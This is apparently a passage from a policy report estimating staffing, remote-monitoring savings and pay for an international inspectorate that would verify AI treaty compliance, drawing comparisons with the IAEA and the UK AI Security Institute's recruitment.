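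If the remaining 56% of compute is in sites that are on average as large as the 86, there are about 109 more sites, for a total of 195. If those sites are on average a tenth as large, the total is about 1,180.

A strict treaty would require even more inspectors. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. If just 1% of those 15 million chips were in clusters of 100, those clusters alone would make 1,500 sites. Even if each inspector spent 100 days a year in the field, quarterly visits would take 1,500 inspectors, more than five times as many as the IAEA has. The draft would let the technical body order states to move their chips into fewer facilities, which could reduce staffing needs more than any change to the inspection schedule.

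The table changes one input at a time from a baseline of 86 sites, four visits, teams of five, five-day visits, 100 field days, and two posts at 20 sites.

| Input | Baseline | Alternative | Inspectors (baseline 286) | Reason for the alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sites | 86 | 195 | 395 | Remaining compute is in equally large sites |
| Sites | 86 | 1,180 | 1,380 | Remaining compute is in sites a tenth as large |
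| Visits a year | 4 | 12 | 458 | Monthly visits |
| People per visit | 5 | 8 | 338 | Spare specialists on each team |
| Days per visit | 5 | 10 | 372 | More servers to check |
| Field days | 100 | 52 | 365 | IAEA average, if it includes travel |
| Sites with permanent posts | 20 | 0 | 86 | Visits only |
| Sites with permanent posts | 20 | 86 | 946 | Permanent presence everywhere |
| Posts per site | 2 | 6 | 686 | Votkinsk staffing |

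Doubling the number of sites, the number of visits, the team size or the number of days adds 86 inspectors in each case, because the formula multiplies these inputs. Of the four, the number of sites could plausibly vary the most. Doubling the permanent posts adds 200 inspectors. Anyone drafting a staffing plan therefore first needs to know how small a site the treaty covers and whether inspectors have to live beside it, since both matter much more than team size.

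Larger data centres would also lengthen visits. Epoch AI finds that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If 125 of the 12,500 servers at a site are dummies, inspectors have a 95% chance of finding at least one by checking 300 servers, which takes about two person-days. At a site ten times larger with the same number of dummies, they would have to check about 3,000 servers to have the same chance, which would take 20 person-days. They could accept a larger number of missing chips instead, but the treaty's limits might not allow it.

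### A published estimate for AI auditors

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many auditors a government would need to oversee advanced AI in a jurisdiction the size of the US. It compares how public bodies and private firms share audits in nine industries. For seven of them, it estimates how many public staff work on audits and scales that number to the size of the US AI industry, which it puts at $25 billion. It then considers which industries AI most resembles. Public bodies tend to do more of the auditing themselves and employ more people where the possible harm is great and a few companies dominate.

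Three industries came out highest on these criteria:

- **Nuclear cybersecurity:** 40 staff, which scales to 1,250–2,000.
- **Medical devices:** 1,200 staff, which scales to 100–200.
- **Aviation:** 1,800 staff, which scales to 600–900.

Stein and colleagues conclude that the AI auditor would need hundreds of full-time staff. They call their figures rough first approximations, and the highest is 20 times the lowest. The nuclear estimate multiplies 40 people by 31 to 50, so a small error in the original count changes the result by hundreds. The aviation estimate needs the least scaling and is probably the most useful of the three.

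Industry size is also a poor guide to how much auditing is needed, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. If the same few labs doubled their sales without building more models or data centres, the method would needlessly double the number of auditors.

Their range overlaps with the 650 to 1,300 staff above, but the two estimates cover different jobs. Stein and colleagues propose a national body that would audit companies' governance, security and models, and leave some of the work to private auditors. The site formula counts people who inspect data centres. An international inspectorate might need both kinds of staff, or it might rely on national auditors and only check their work.

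The site formula leaves out the staff needed to test models. Stein and colleagues assume that some audits need up to a dozen auditors to gather evidence about a single threat. If an agreement required testing 20 models a year for four threats each, and each test took twelve people one month, testing would need 80 full-time staff. The numbers of models and threats are invented, but the example shows that testing could need more machine-learning specialists than all the site visits combined.

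Interviews would add far fewer staff. Scher and colleagues want to restrict certain research, and they think thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it. If each interview took half an hour and three staff, interviewing 10,000 researchers would take 15,000 staff hours. That is about a year's work for nine full-time staff, not counting travel and preparation.

The inspectorate might also need its largest staff at the start. Under the draft treaty, states have 120 days to move all covered clusters into declared facilities, with inspectors checking the process. If a first inspection took eight people ten days, 86 sites would need 6,880 person-days in those four months. An inspector who can travel 100 days a year has about 33 available in that period, so the inspectorate would need 208 visiting inspectors, more than it would need for quarterly visits to the same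 sites. START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the US and the Soviet Union, likewise involved hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies keep some spare capacity or maintain a pool of accredited outside experts whom they can appoint quickly. For a new inspectorate, such a pool would be cheaper than hiring 208 people when half of them would not be needed later.

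### Whether remote monitoring and AI tools would cut the numbers

Andersson Sundén and colleagues would make remote monitoring the main form of verification. A network would collect power-grid data, chip export records, patterns of cloud use and data that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit a site when the data looked abnormal or a state asked them to, and would routinely visit the most important facilities. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, without one government having to accuse another.

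How much this saves depends on false alarms. If each of 86 sites produced one alarm a week, analysts would have 4,472 a year to examine. At half a day each, that is work for about ten people. If 5% of the alarms led to a visit by five people for five days, the visits would need 56 inspectors at 100 field days each, compared with 86 for quarterly visits. That is 30 fewer inspectors but ten more analysts, a net saving of about 20 people. If 8% of the alarms led to visits, there would be no saving, even before counting the analysts. Nobody has run such a network on AI data centres, so the real rate is unknown.

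Replacing permanent posts with on-chip monitoring would reduce headcount more. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop monitoring that could withstand a capable state with much to lose if caught. But they think fitting it to existing chips could take one to two years if inspectors already track those chips. If the monitoring worked, most of the 200 resident inspectors could leave.

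The IAEA has long used remote monitoring, with mixed results. An older IAEA page lists 250 inspectors, over 900 facilities and over 2,000 inspections in 2009. Since then, the number of facilities has grown by more than 40%, but the number of inspectors by only about 10%. Technology and less frequent visits to states with a clean record probably helped the IAEA cover more facilities per inspector.

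But inspectors didn't spend less time in the field, with nearly 14,000 days there in 2018, according to the IAEA, and slightly more in 2023. The amount of nuclear material under safeguards grew by nearly a quarter between 2010 and 2018, so the tools seem to have helped a similar number of people do more work. The IAEA credited remote monitoring with saving about 277 days of inspection in 2010, roughly the number of days three inspectors are allowed to travel in a year.

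The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes newer software that uses deep learning to review surveillance images. The agency has authorised it at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan, and says it substantially reduces the time inspectors spend on review. Remote transmission also saves inspectors from having to collect data at the facility.

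The department also needs technicians to install, test and replace its equipment. The same report lists about 55,600 items in the department's register, which cost more than €259 million and are spread across its headquarters and 59 states. This helps explain why the department has more than twice as many other staff as inspectors, and why the number of inspectors can fall without the inspectorate shrinking.

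The IAEA hopes that AI will help it cope with a growing workload and a tight budget. To use AI this way, it also wants a new data platform, rules for using AI and staff who understand the technology, according to its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026). The regular budget pays for inspections, but upgrades like these depend heavily on voluntary contributions. A new inspectorate that planned to use AI to reduce the number of staff it needed would have to pay for such upgrades before it saw the savings.

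An AI inspectorate could probably automate more of its work than the IAEA has. Nuclear inspectors have to measure physical material, whereas much of the evidence about a training run is already digital. AI agents could read all of the code and logs, while a human team would only have time to read samples.

People would still have to check the AI agents' work, and the companies under inspection know better than almost anyone how to fool an AI system. If a tool misses one violation in a company's records and people recheck a random tenth of what it clears, they have a 10% chance of finding the violation. If the company repeats the violation 20 times and the tool misses it every time, the chance of finding at least one instance rises to 88%. Sampling therefore works well against repeated cheating, but to catch a violation that involves only a single large training run, people would have to recheck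 nearly every large run themselves.

Tools could take over much of the work of camera reviewers and supply-chain analysts, who are fairly easy to hire. The tools would save less labor in rechecking training runs, where savings matter most. That work would require machine-learning engineers, and an inspectorate with 20 to 33 of them on its visiting teams has few to spare.

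## The pay gap with frontier labs

A senior engineer at OpenAI keeps about $600,000 a year after tax, while an experienced inspector on the United Nations pay scale would keep about $150,000. Nearly all of the difference comes from shares. The engineer would keep about $205,000 from salary alone. An inspectorate could afford to match lab salaries for the few dozen machine-learning engineers it needs, but matching the shares as well would cost several times as much.

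### What frontier labs pay

The best salary data come from US visa filings, in which employers state the base salary of each foreign worker they sponsor. Ellis' *OpenAI OpCo, LLC H1B Salaries*, a compilation of these filings for 2026, gives medians of $255,000 for OpenAI's software engineers and $360,000 for its research scientists, whose salaries run from $178,000 to $685,000. Foreign workers' salaries may not be typical, but job adverts show similar numbers. OpenAI offers $266,000 to $445,000 for one software engineering post. Anthropic seems to pay more. Its advert for a *Research Engineer, Search and Knowledge Post-Training* gives a range of $500,000 to $850,000.

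Data that separate salary, bonus and shares at a given level of seniority are scarcer. Pin, a recruitment company, cites figures from the pay-comparison site Levels.fyi for OpenAI's level L5, roughly a senior engineer. Total pay is $1.15 million a year, made up of $336,000 in salary, $774,000 in shares and about $40,000 that is presumably bonus. At the junior end, many OpenAI salaries start at just over $200,000, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026).

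The most extreme offers go to a small group. According to Fortune (2026), labs compete most fiercely for fewer than 1,000 research scientists who can build the most advanced language models. Kabir (2026) reports in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* that one researcher joined Meta for a package reportedly worth over $1 billion and left after a year. An inspectorate needs engineers who have worked on large training runs and can tell when a record of one looks wrong, rather than researchers from this small group.

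Company averages are higher than the L5 figure suggests:

- **OpenAI, 2025:** share awards averaged $1.5 million for each of about 4,000 employees, according to Fore.
- **Anthropic, third quarter of 2026:** staff cost $106,920 each per month, or about $1.28 million a year, according to Kabir.
- **OpenAI's UK arm, 2025:** 110 staff cost about £2.3 million each (roughly $3 million), of which £168 million out of a total £258 million was shares, according to Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*.

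A few very large awards can pull an average far above what most people get, and the accounting cost of shares can differ from what an employee eventually receives for them. The British salaries, which average £794,000, may also be overstated. Wages and shares make up all but £2.7 million of the £258 million, and that remainder is too small to cover the payroll tax UK employers owe, so the wage figure probably includes some of that tax.

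*AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic employees have already cashed out $14 billion in shares. Candidates therefore have good reason to treat these shares as real money, even though shares in a private company can be hard to sell and might be worth less to them than the stated price.

### How a UN salary works

The IAEA belongs to the UN common system, the shared pay scales and employment conditions of the United Nations and most related agencies. Professional staff have grades from P-1 to P-5, each divided into steps that they move up with time in the post. Specialist inspectors would mostly be P-3 to P-5. A P-4 post usually requires at least seven years of relevant experience.

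The International Civil Service Commission (ICSC) publishes the rates in its *Salary scale for the Professional and higher categories*. An ICSC circular, Pagan (2026), in *Impact on the post adjustment classification of duty stations*, works through the pay of a P-4 at step six in Paris who has a dependent spouse or is a single parent. Over a year, the calculation goes like this:

1. The gross base salary is $122,691.
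2. An internal tax called staff assessment takes 17% of the first $50,000, 24% of the next $50,000 and 30% of the rest, which leaves $95,384.
3. A cost-of-living supplement, the post adjustment, adds 56.2% of that, or about $53,600.
4. The family allowance adds 6% of the new total, or about $8,900.
5. The employee's pension contribution takes about $17,000, which leaves take-home pay of $141,000.

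Most countries don't tax UN salaries. The US does tax its citizens, but international organisations generally reimburse them. Staff abroad can also get help with school fees, rent and trips home. The pension is generous because contributions are based on a notional salary well above the real one. For a P-4, that notional salary is up to $264,379, according to the ICSC. The employer contributes twice as much as the employee, or about $34,000 a year in the Paris example.

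The post adjustment differs by city and changes with exchange rates. The adjustments for Vienna and The Hague are probably close to those for Paris and Sweden, the two European examples in Pagan's circular. The table shows pay from the first step to the thirteenth for a single person, before pension contributions.

| Grade | Net base salary | With Sweden's adjustment (47.8%) | With Paris's adjustment (56.2%) |
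| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P-3 | $71,000–92,000 | $105,000–136,000 | $111,000–144,000 |
| P-4 | $86,000–108,000 | $127,000–160,000 | $134,000–169,000 |
| P-5 | $103,000–126,000 | $152,000–187,000 | $161,000–198,000 |

The base salary scale rose by 1.6% in January 2026, but take-home pay stayed almost the same because the ICSC cut the post adjustment to match.

Real increases in UN salaries depend on what the US government pays its own staff. Under the Noblemaire principle, which dates from the League of Nations, international salaries follow those of the best-paid national civil service, so that the organisation can recruit from every country. The UN uses the US federal civil service as its benchmark and aims to pay staff in New York about 15% more, after tax, than their equivalents in Washington. But the main federal pay scale stops just short of $200,000 before tax, so the US government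 can't match the labs either.

### The gap after tax

Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and that senior machine-learning engineers at frontier labs may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The range for engineers looks about right, though the average cost of OpenAI's UK staff is at the top of it. The range for inspectors is too low. It is close to the net base salaries in the table, so it probably leaves out the post adjustment, which raises pay by about half. The comparison is also between inspectors' tax-free pay and engineers' pay before tax.

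A fairer comparison uses a single P-4 official at step six, who gets about $150,000 with the Paris adjustment. The lab figures below are estimates for a single person in California at 2026 tax rates, rounded to the nearest $5,000. They cover salary only.

| Post | Salary before tax | After tax | Difference from the P-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI data-centre building-services coordinator | $186,000 (midpoint) | $125,000 | –$25,000 |
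| OpenAI software engineer | $255,000 (median) | $165,000 | +$15,000 |
| OpenAI security engineer | $317,500 (midpoint) | $195,000 | +$45,000 |
| OpenAI research scientist | $360,000 (median) | $220,000 | +$70,000 |
| OpenAI hardware engineer | $402,500 (mean) | $240,000 | +$90,000 |
| OpenAI data-centre electrical engineer | $467,500 (midpoint) | $275,000 | +$125,000 |
| Anthropic research engineer | $675,000 (midpoint) | $375,000 | +$225,000 |

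Adding the L5 engineer's shares and bonus increases the difference to about $450,000. The table also leaves out the UN pension and allowances, which would narrow the gap for someone who stays several years or has children at school.

The gap is much smaller at less famous companies. Software engineers at lesser-known start-ups valued at over $1 billion commonly get around $250,000, according to *What top US tech firms pay their employees* (Nguyen, 2025). After tax in California, that is about $160,000, well within the P-4 range. Carta's *How AI is changing the compensation game for VC-backed startups* reports that well-paid engineers at AI start-ups worth over $500 million get $320,000 and 0.146% of the company. At a valuation of $500 million, the stake is worth $730,000 on paper, or about $180,000 a year if the engineer earns it over four years, but most start-ups' shares are much harder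 to sell than OpenAI's. An inspectorate that can't afford L5 engineers could still make a competitive offer to people one tier down, many of whom have trained models.

### Chip engineers, data-centre engineers and cryptographers

At the frontier labs, the pay gap is no smaller for specialists outside machine learning. *Here’s How Much Money OpenAI Employees Make* (Shibu, 2026) reports salaries of $250,000 to $555,000 for OpenAI's hardware engineers. The $402,500 average in the table, from America by Numbers' *H1B Visa Salaries at OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, is based on only four filings, but it is higher than the median for research scientists.

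OpenAI also pays heavily for people who can design data centres. Its advert for a *Data Center Research & Development Engineer, Electrical* (2025) offers $380,000 to $555,000, and the mechanical equivalent offers $310,000 to $460,000, both with shares on top. Inspectors don't have to design new kinds of data centre, so a closer match may be the *MEP Coordinator, Mechanical* (2025), who coordinates the mechanical, electrical and plumbing work on a site for $144,000 to $228,000 plus shares and a possible bonus. On salary alone, an inspectorate could outbid OpenAI for some of these coordinators.

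Pay in the wider market is even easier to match. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put median pay in May 2024 at about $155,000 for computer hardware engineers and $112,000 for electrical engineers. That leaves roughly $110,000 and $85,000 after tax, no more than a newly hired P-3 would get in Paris. The inspectorate should therefore have little trouble paying for engineers who can trace cables and check cooling systems, but these medians are a poor guide to what it would have to pay the few people who can break into a secure chip.

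The closest lab job for a cryptographer is security engineer, which pays $310,000 to $325,000 before shares. Cryptographers probably have the smallest pay gap of the scarce specialists, because many work in universities, where they rarely get shares. This is a guess, and a cryptographer who also understands AI hardware might get a much better offer.

### Ways to raise pay

The simplest remedy is to give scarce specialists a higher grade. Moving a P-4 at step six to the same step of P-5 adds about $27,000 a year, which would close half the salary gap with a security engineer. But a higher grade would do little to match the shares that frontier labs offer. Even an under-secretary-general, at the top of the UN scale, would get only about $271,000 in Paris, less than half of what the L5 engineer keeps. Higher grades also normally come with managerial duties, and the inspectorate would waste a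 good engineer's skills if it made them spend half the week managing staff.

A fixed-term supplement is more flexible. The inspectorate could pay it only for listed skills, review the list every two years and stop paying it when demand for those skills falls. It could also hold back part of the money until the end of the second or third year, as labs do with shares, so that someone who leaves early gets less. But a machine-learning engineer might earn more than their manager, other specialists would ask for the same supplement, and governments that already find UN salaries too high would object.

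Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, argued that the agency should reconsider its salary structure as well as its short contracts. In *Identifying the Right Skills and Expertise* (2010), he proposed letting new staff choose a contract more like those in the private sector, which would allow the agency to keep good specialists for longer and dismiss poor performers with notice and compensation. He warned that the main obstacle would be resistance to change, including from member states. A new inspectorate could avoid some of that resistance by writing such contracts into its staff rules before it hires anyone.

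An AI inspectorate could also stay out of the UN common system. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank set their own salaries, using private employers as well as governments for comparison. A treaty could give the inspectorate the same freedom. But it would have to negotiate its own pay scale with the member states, and staff might find it harder to move between the inspectorate and UN agencies without losing pension rights.

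Singapore's public service aims for its pay to "broadly keep pace with, but not lead, the market", according to NTUC, the country's trade union congress. The service's latest pay review gives eligible officers 2% to 9% more, with the largest rises where the gap with the market is widest. Regular reviews like this can stop a small gap from growing, but a 9% rise would give a P-4 official in Paris only $13,000 more.

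US financial regulators went further. According to the Government Accountability Office, about a third of the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) left between 1998 and 2000. In 2002 Congress freed the SEC from the ordinary federal pay scale so that it could match the banking regulators' pay. Turnover fell afterwards, but the dotcom crash had also made private jobs scarcer, so it is hard to say how much the higher pay helped. The SEC also only had to compete with law firms and banks, which didn't give most of their mid-career staff shares worth twice their salary.

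High public pay also attracts political attention. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, is funded by fees on companies and brokers and paid its chair over $670,000 a year. The SEC, which oversees it, cut that salary by about half for 2026. An inspectorate that needed yearly approval for its pay supplements could lose its specialists in a single budget round, so it should try to secure funding for the supplements several years at a time.

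Part-time and sabbatical posts would cost less. A university cryptographer could keep their job and spend 50 days a year reviewing the inspectorate's tools. At $2,000 a day, that comes to $100,000 a year. Part-time work suits review and development, but is less suitable for inspections, which involve travel at short notice. Lab engineers could take a sabbatical of a year or two, but they would give up about $450,000 a year if their shares stopped accruing. They would also have a conflict of interest if they planned to return.

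Using contractors doesn't close the pay gap, because their employers also pay market rates and then add a margin. Their advantage is that the inspectorate can stop paying when the work ends. If it contracted 200 experts for a year to develop partial re-running, at an assumed $500,000 each, the bill would be $100 million. The inspectorate would pay this only once and wouldn't have to find permanent work for 200 people.

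### What a supplement would cost

Forty supplements would cover the 20 to 33 machine-learning engineers on the visiting teams, plus a few hardware-security experts and cryptographers. The alternative is to give a supplement to everyone in a founding staff of 200. The table gives the yearly cost of each option for three sizes of supplement.

| Supplement per person | What it matches | 40 specialists | Staff of 200 |
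| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $70,000 | Salary of the median OpenAI research scientist | $2.8 million | $14 million |
| $225,000 | Half of the L5 gap, including shares | $9 million | $45 million |
| $450,000 | All of the L5 gap, including shares | $18 million | $90 million |

These figures are based on the assumption that supplements are tax-free and don't count towards pensions. Reimbursing a US citizen for the tax could increase the cost by roughly half.

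Without supplements, 200 staff at P-4 step six would cost about $37 million a year in pay and employer pension contributions. Paying 40 people the smallest supplement would add 8% to that, and paying them the largest would add about half. Paying the largest to all 200 would more than triple the wage bill, and much of the money would go to supply-chain analysts, lawyers and technicians who have no comparable offer from a lab.

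The version for 40 is clearly better value. Even the largest supplement would cost $18 million a year, about what Anthropic spends on its staff in a day. Any group of governments that took the agreement seriously could afford that. It may be harder to get them to agree to pay some international civil servants $600,000 tax-free, more than twice what an under-secretary-general is paid.

The inspectorate could reasonably start by offering about 40 people a supplement of $70,000 to $100,000 each, with part of it held back until the third year. That would remove most of the salary gap with OpenAI's research scientists and hardware engineers. The inspectorate would then see how many good candidates are willing to give up company shares, and could raise the supplement if too few applied.

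### Working for less money

Some people would accept the lower pay because they believe in the work, want to see inside several labs, or hope to influence how governments handle AI. Some evidence suggests that many would, but it is weak.

Pin cites a 2025 finding by the investment firm SignalFire that Anthropic kept 80% of its hires for two years while paying meaningfully less than OpenAI. Pin attributes this to culture and mission, which is plausible because Anthropic has always presented itself as concerned with safety. But its employees also had shares that were rising fast and that they might lose by leaving. At most, the finding shows that mission can influence a choice between two very well-paid jobs, which is very different from leaving a job that pays over a million dollars a year for one that pays $150,000.

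The researcher who left Meta after a year shows that money doesn't keep everyone. But one departure is hardly evidence of public spirit, and Kabir doesn't give the researcher's reasons for leaving.

Employers' behaviour suggests that money matters a great deal. OpenAI said it was "recalibrating" pay after Meta poached its staff, according to Shibu, and it spends 46.2% of its revenue on share awards, according to Fore. It would have little reason to do this if its employees cared mainly about the mission. But a company that needs to keep thousands of people has to pay enough to keep those most likely to leave. An inspectorate needs to persuade only about 40, so it can look for people who care less about money than most.

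The money that labs have already paid their staff may help the inspectorate recruit them. Someone who takes home $600,000 a year and lives on $150,000 saves $450,000, so after three years they have $1.35 million before any investment gains. They could then move to the inspectorate without spending any less. They would give up further savings, but that probably matters less to someone who already has plenty. The $14 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic staff have cashed out suggests many people are in this position, and Anthropic's planned stock market listing could create more. They would still have to give up any remaining shares in the companies they inspected.

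People who got rich at American labs are a narrow group, and an inspectorate that relied on them would struggle to convince China or anyone else that it was neutral. Younger engineers with student debt or families to support can't take the same pay cut. Access is also worth less to inspectors because they usually have to keep everything they see secret.

National AI institutes are a more direct test because they already ask people to leave labs for public salaries. But unlike an international inspectorate, they seldom ask recruits to move to another country.

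## How the UK AI Security Institute recruited its technical staff

The UK AI Security Institute had 14 researchers in 2023 and more than 100 technical staff by 2026. Its best-paid engineers take home about $120,000 a year after tax, less than the $150,000 an experienced inspector on the UN scale would. A public body can therefore hire a useful number of frontier AI specialists without matching the labs' pay. But the institute has the support of a single government, an office in London and the labs' consent to its tests. An international inspectorate would probably have none of these.

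### From 14 researchers to more than 100

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak launched a Frontier AI Taskforce in June 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025 the technology secretary told MPs that it would be renamed the AI Security Institute (Kyle, 2025), though some government documents still use the old name.

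The available staff counts cover different groups:

- **2023:** 14 researchers in the taskforce, according to the government's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*.
- **About two years after the launch:** around 120 researchers, engineers and programme managers in the institute's Research Unit, according to the AI Security Institute's *Deputy Director Research Unit (Artificial Intelligence)*, a job advert.
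- **Spring 2026:** around 250 staff in total, according to another advert, the AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*.
- **October 2026:** over 100 technical staff, according to the AI Security Institute's website.

The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the institute had roughly 100 employees, which fits the other figures only if that count excludes non-technical staff. The figures are too rounded to show whether the technical team has grown in the past year.

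If the Research Unit took two years to reach 120 people, it grew by four or five a month, net of departures. At that pace, an inspectorate would take about nine months to hire the 40 or so scarce specialists it needs. It would hire only about 18 of them in the 120 days that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows for moving clusters, so it would have to start recruiting well before the treaty took effect.

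The institute's recruits come from frontier labs, start-ups, universities, intelligence agencies and other parts of government. It advertises "senior alumni" of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, but doesn't say how many. The New York Times reports that many staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some of them called a "tour of duty". Others joined early in their careers. The 25-year-old American who leads the red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, studied at Harvard and chose the institute over a job in San Francisco. Someone like him gives up a high salary but has no unvested shares to lose, so he is probably easier to recruit than a senior engineer who has spent four years at a lab.

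### Salaries and the technical allowance

About half of an engineer's pay at the institute is a technical allowance on top of an ordinary civil service salary. The AI Security Institute's advert *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, which closed in June 2026, lists five levels. The last column of the table shows estimated pay for the middle of each level, before pension contributions, rounded to the nearest $5,000.

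| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total | After tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | £37,150 | £27,850–37,850 | £65,000–75,000 | $70,000 |
| 4 | £44,195 | £40,805–50,805 | £85,000–95,000 | $85,000 |
| 5 | £58,040 | £46,960–56,960 | £105,000–115,000 | $95,000 |
| 6 | £71,525 | £53,475–63,475 | £125,000–135,000 | $110,000 |
| 7 | £71,525 | £73,475 | £145,000 | $120,000 |

The institute expected to fill this post at level 4, or possibly level 5 for an exceptional candidate. A level 4 engineer takes home about $85,000, while a new UN employee in Paris at grade P-3, several grades below the top of the UN scale, would take home $111,000. Some senior leaders at the institute earn more than £145,000, but the maximum salary for engineers is less than a fifth of the £794,000 that OpenAI's UK arm appears to pay its staff on average, excluding shares.

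The allowance lets the institute pay engineers more without changing the civil service pay scale. It also saves money on pensions, because the employer contributes 28.97% of the base salary and nothing on the allowance. For someone at level 7, the employer contributes about £21,000 a year, compared with £42,000 if the contribution were based on the whole £145,000.

The £145,000 pay ceiling probably has more to do with what the rest of the civil service would tolerate than with a lack of money. Many engineers already earn more than one of the institute's senior managers, the deputy director who runs recruitment, finance and operations, who is paid between £81,000 and £117,800. The government has put £360 million into the institute, according to The New York Times, which doesn't say over how many years. If all 120 people in the Research Unit were at level 7, their pay and pension contributions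 would cost about £20 million a year, and raising everyone's pay by half would add less than £9 million.

### Class Approvals

British civil servants normally get their jobs through fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which enforces this rule, can allow exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them. The institute approached the Commission in 2024 because AI specialists are used to starting a job about a week after they apply, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

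Together they tried out "Class Approvals", which work like this:

1. The department makes a case for a type of job. In this instance it argued that the institute had to start work quickly and that nobody elsewhere in government had the necessary skills.
2. The Commission sets conditions on the roles and on how the institute chooses people, including technical and behavioural interviews.
3. The institute appoints anyone who meets the conditions, without asking the Commission about each person.
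4. The department reports the appointments, and twice a year the Commission publishes the names of the more senior appointees.

The important change is in the third step. Under an ordinary senior exception, the department has to find a candidate, apply for permission and wait, and a lab can make the same person an offer in the meantime. With a Class Approval, the department gets permission before it starts searching. The trial covered only a few people at first. As the institute's reporting improved, the Civil Service Commission raised the number of exceptions the department could make, and it has since extended the method to other organisations.

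The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 appointments at the institute between April and October 2025. Pay Band 2 is normally a director's grade, but the list is based on salary as well as rank, and seven of the 15 are research or software engineers. The others include the heads of testing and alignment and the chief information security officer. The institute probably made more appointments under these approvals, because the list leaves out junior posts and people whose names the government withheld.

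All 15 have two-year temporary appointments. The other 18 people on the list, mostly lawyers and academics, are on secondment to other public bodies and programmes. The institute seems to have preferred to employ its specialists directly, at least at this level. A secondment from a frontier lab would have solved the pay problem, but the engineer would have stayed on the payroll of a company whose models the institute tests.

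It is hard to say how much the new method helped, because the Commission was describing its own success and didn't report how long hiring took before or after the change. But Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at the institute who has criticised other parts of its hiring, also credits these exceptions with helping it attract strong technical people. A technical candidate can face as many as six stages, which few employers could complete within a week: an application review, a screening call, a technical assessment, a research interview, a behavioural interview and a final interview with senior leaders.

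### Specialist recruiters and access to the prime minister

The institute has its own recruitment team, which seeks out researchers and engineers "who would not normally be available to government" and tries to persuade them to accept an offer. The team goes to conferences and keeps in touch with AI safety researchers. When it was still called the AI Safety Institute, the institute wanted its head of talent to be comfortable leaving a post empty rather than making a mediocre hire.

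The AI Security Institute also promises technical staff things that many universities and start-ups can't offer, including access to several frontier models before release, plenty of computing power, freedom from commercial pressure and opportunities to publish. Staff also get to see governments use their work. Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until September 2026.

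The institute's warnings can reach the prime minister quickly, which may appeal to researchers who leave a lab to influence policy. On 29 November 2026 its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and published it that afternoon.

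### Clearance, promotion and selection panels

In a July 2026 interview, GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Wallich said that security clearance was one of the remaining difficulties. The process is long, and it can stop experts without many years of residence in Britain from sharing what they know in classified meetings. The institute can hire people of any nationality for some technical roles and requires only a basic check before they start. But it strongly prefers people who could pass a counter-terrorism check, and some posts require higher clearance. A foreign engineer might discover that a model can help someone make a pathogen, then have to let a colleague brief the security services.

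Clearance rules can also affect the hiring of recruiters. When the institute looked for a head of talent and operations to cover parental leave in spring 2026, it considered only people who already held the higher "Security Check" clearance. It wanted someone who understood how technology companies hire, but few recruiters at such companies would have had that clearance. Because the post was temporary, the institute may not have had time to vet an outsider.

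Rigid promotion rules were another source of frustration, according to Wallich. The salary levels may explain why. Each level spans only £10,000, except level 7, which is a single figure, with a £10,000 gap between one level and the next. An engineer at the top of level 4 earns £95,000 and can't get a rise without promotion to level 5. A manager at a lab who wanted to keep that engineer could offer more shares the same week.

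Wallich also thinks that name-blind recruitment and standard selection panels can miss people with rare skills. Hiding names is meant to reduce bias, but the institute asks technical candidates for publications, blog posts or other public work, which usually shows the author's name. A panel that ignored this work would lose some of the best evidence of what a candidate can do. A standard panel may also include nobody who knows the candidate's specialism, so it may favour people who are good at describing their work to non-specialists. Class Approvals reduce this problem for some posts because they require technical interviews. Wallich is giving only his own view, and he doesn't say how many good candidates the institute lost.

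### Departures and political changes

It is less clear how well the institute keeps people than how it hires them. The best-documented changes are at the top:

- Ollie Ilott, a former director, became interim head of AI at the parent department in August 2025, according to Dunton (2026), in *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*.
- Adam Beaumont was interim director in May 2026. By October the director was Henry de Zoete.
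- Leung gave up her full-time roles at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She stayed on as vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University.
- Geoffrey Irving was advising the institute's model transparency team in June 2026. By October he was co-founder and chief scientist of another organisation, Resolution, according to the witness list in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026).

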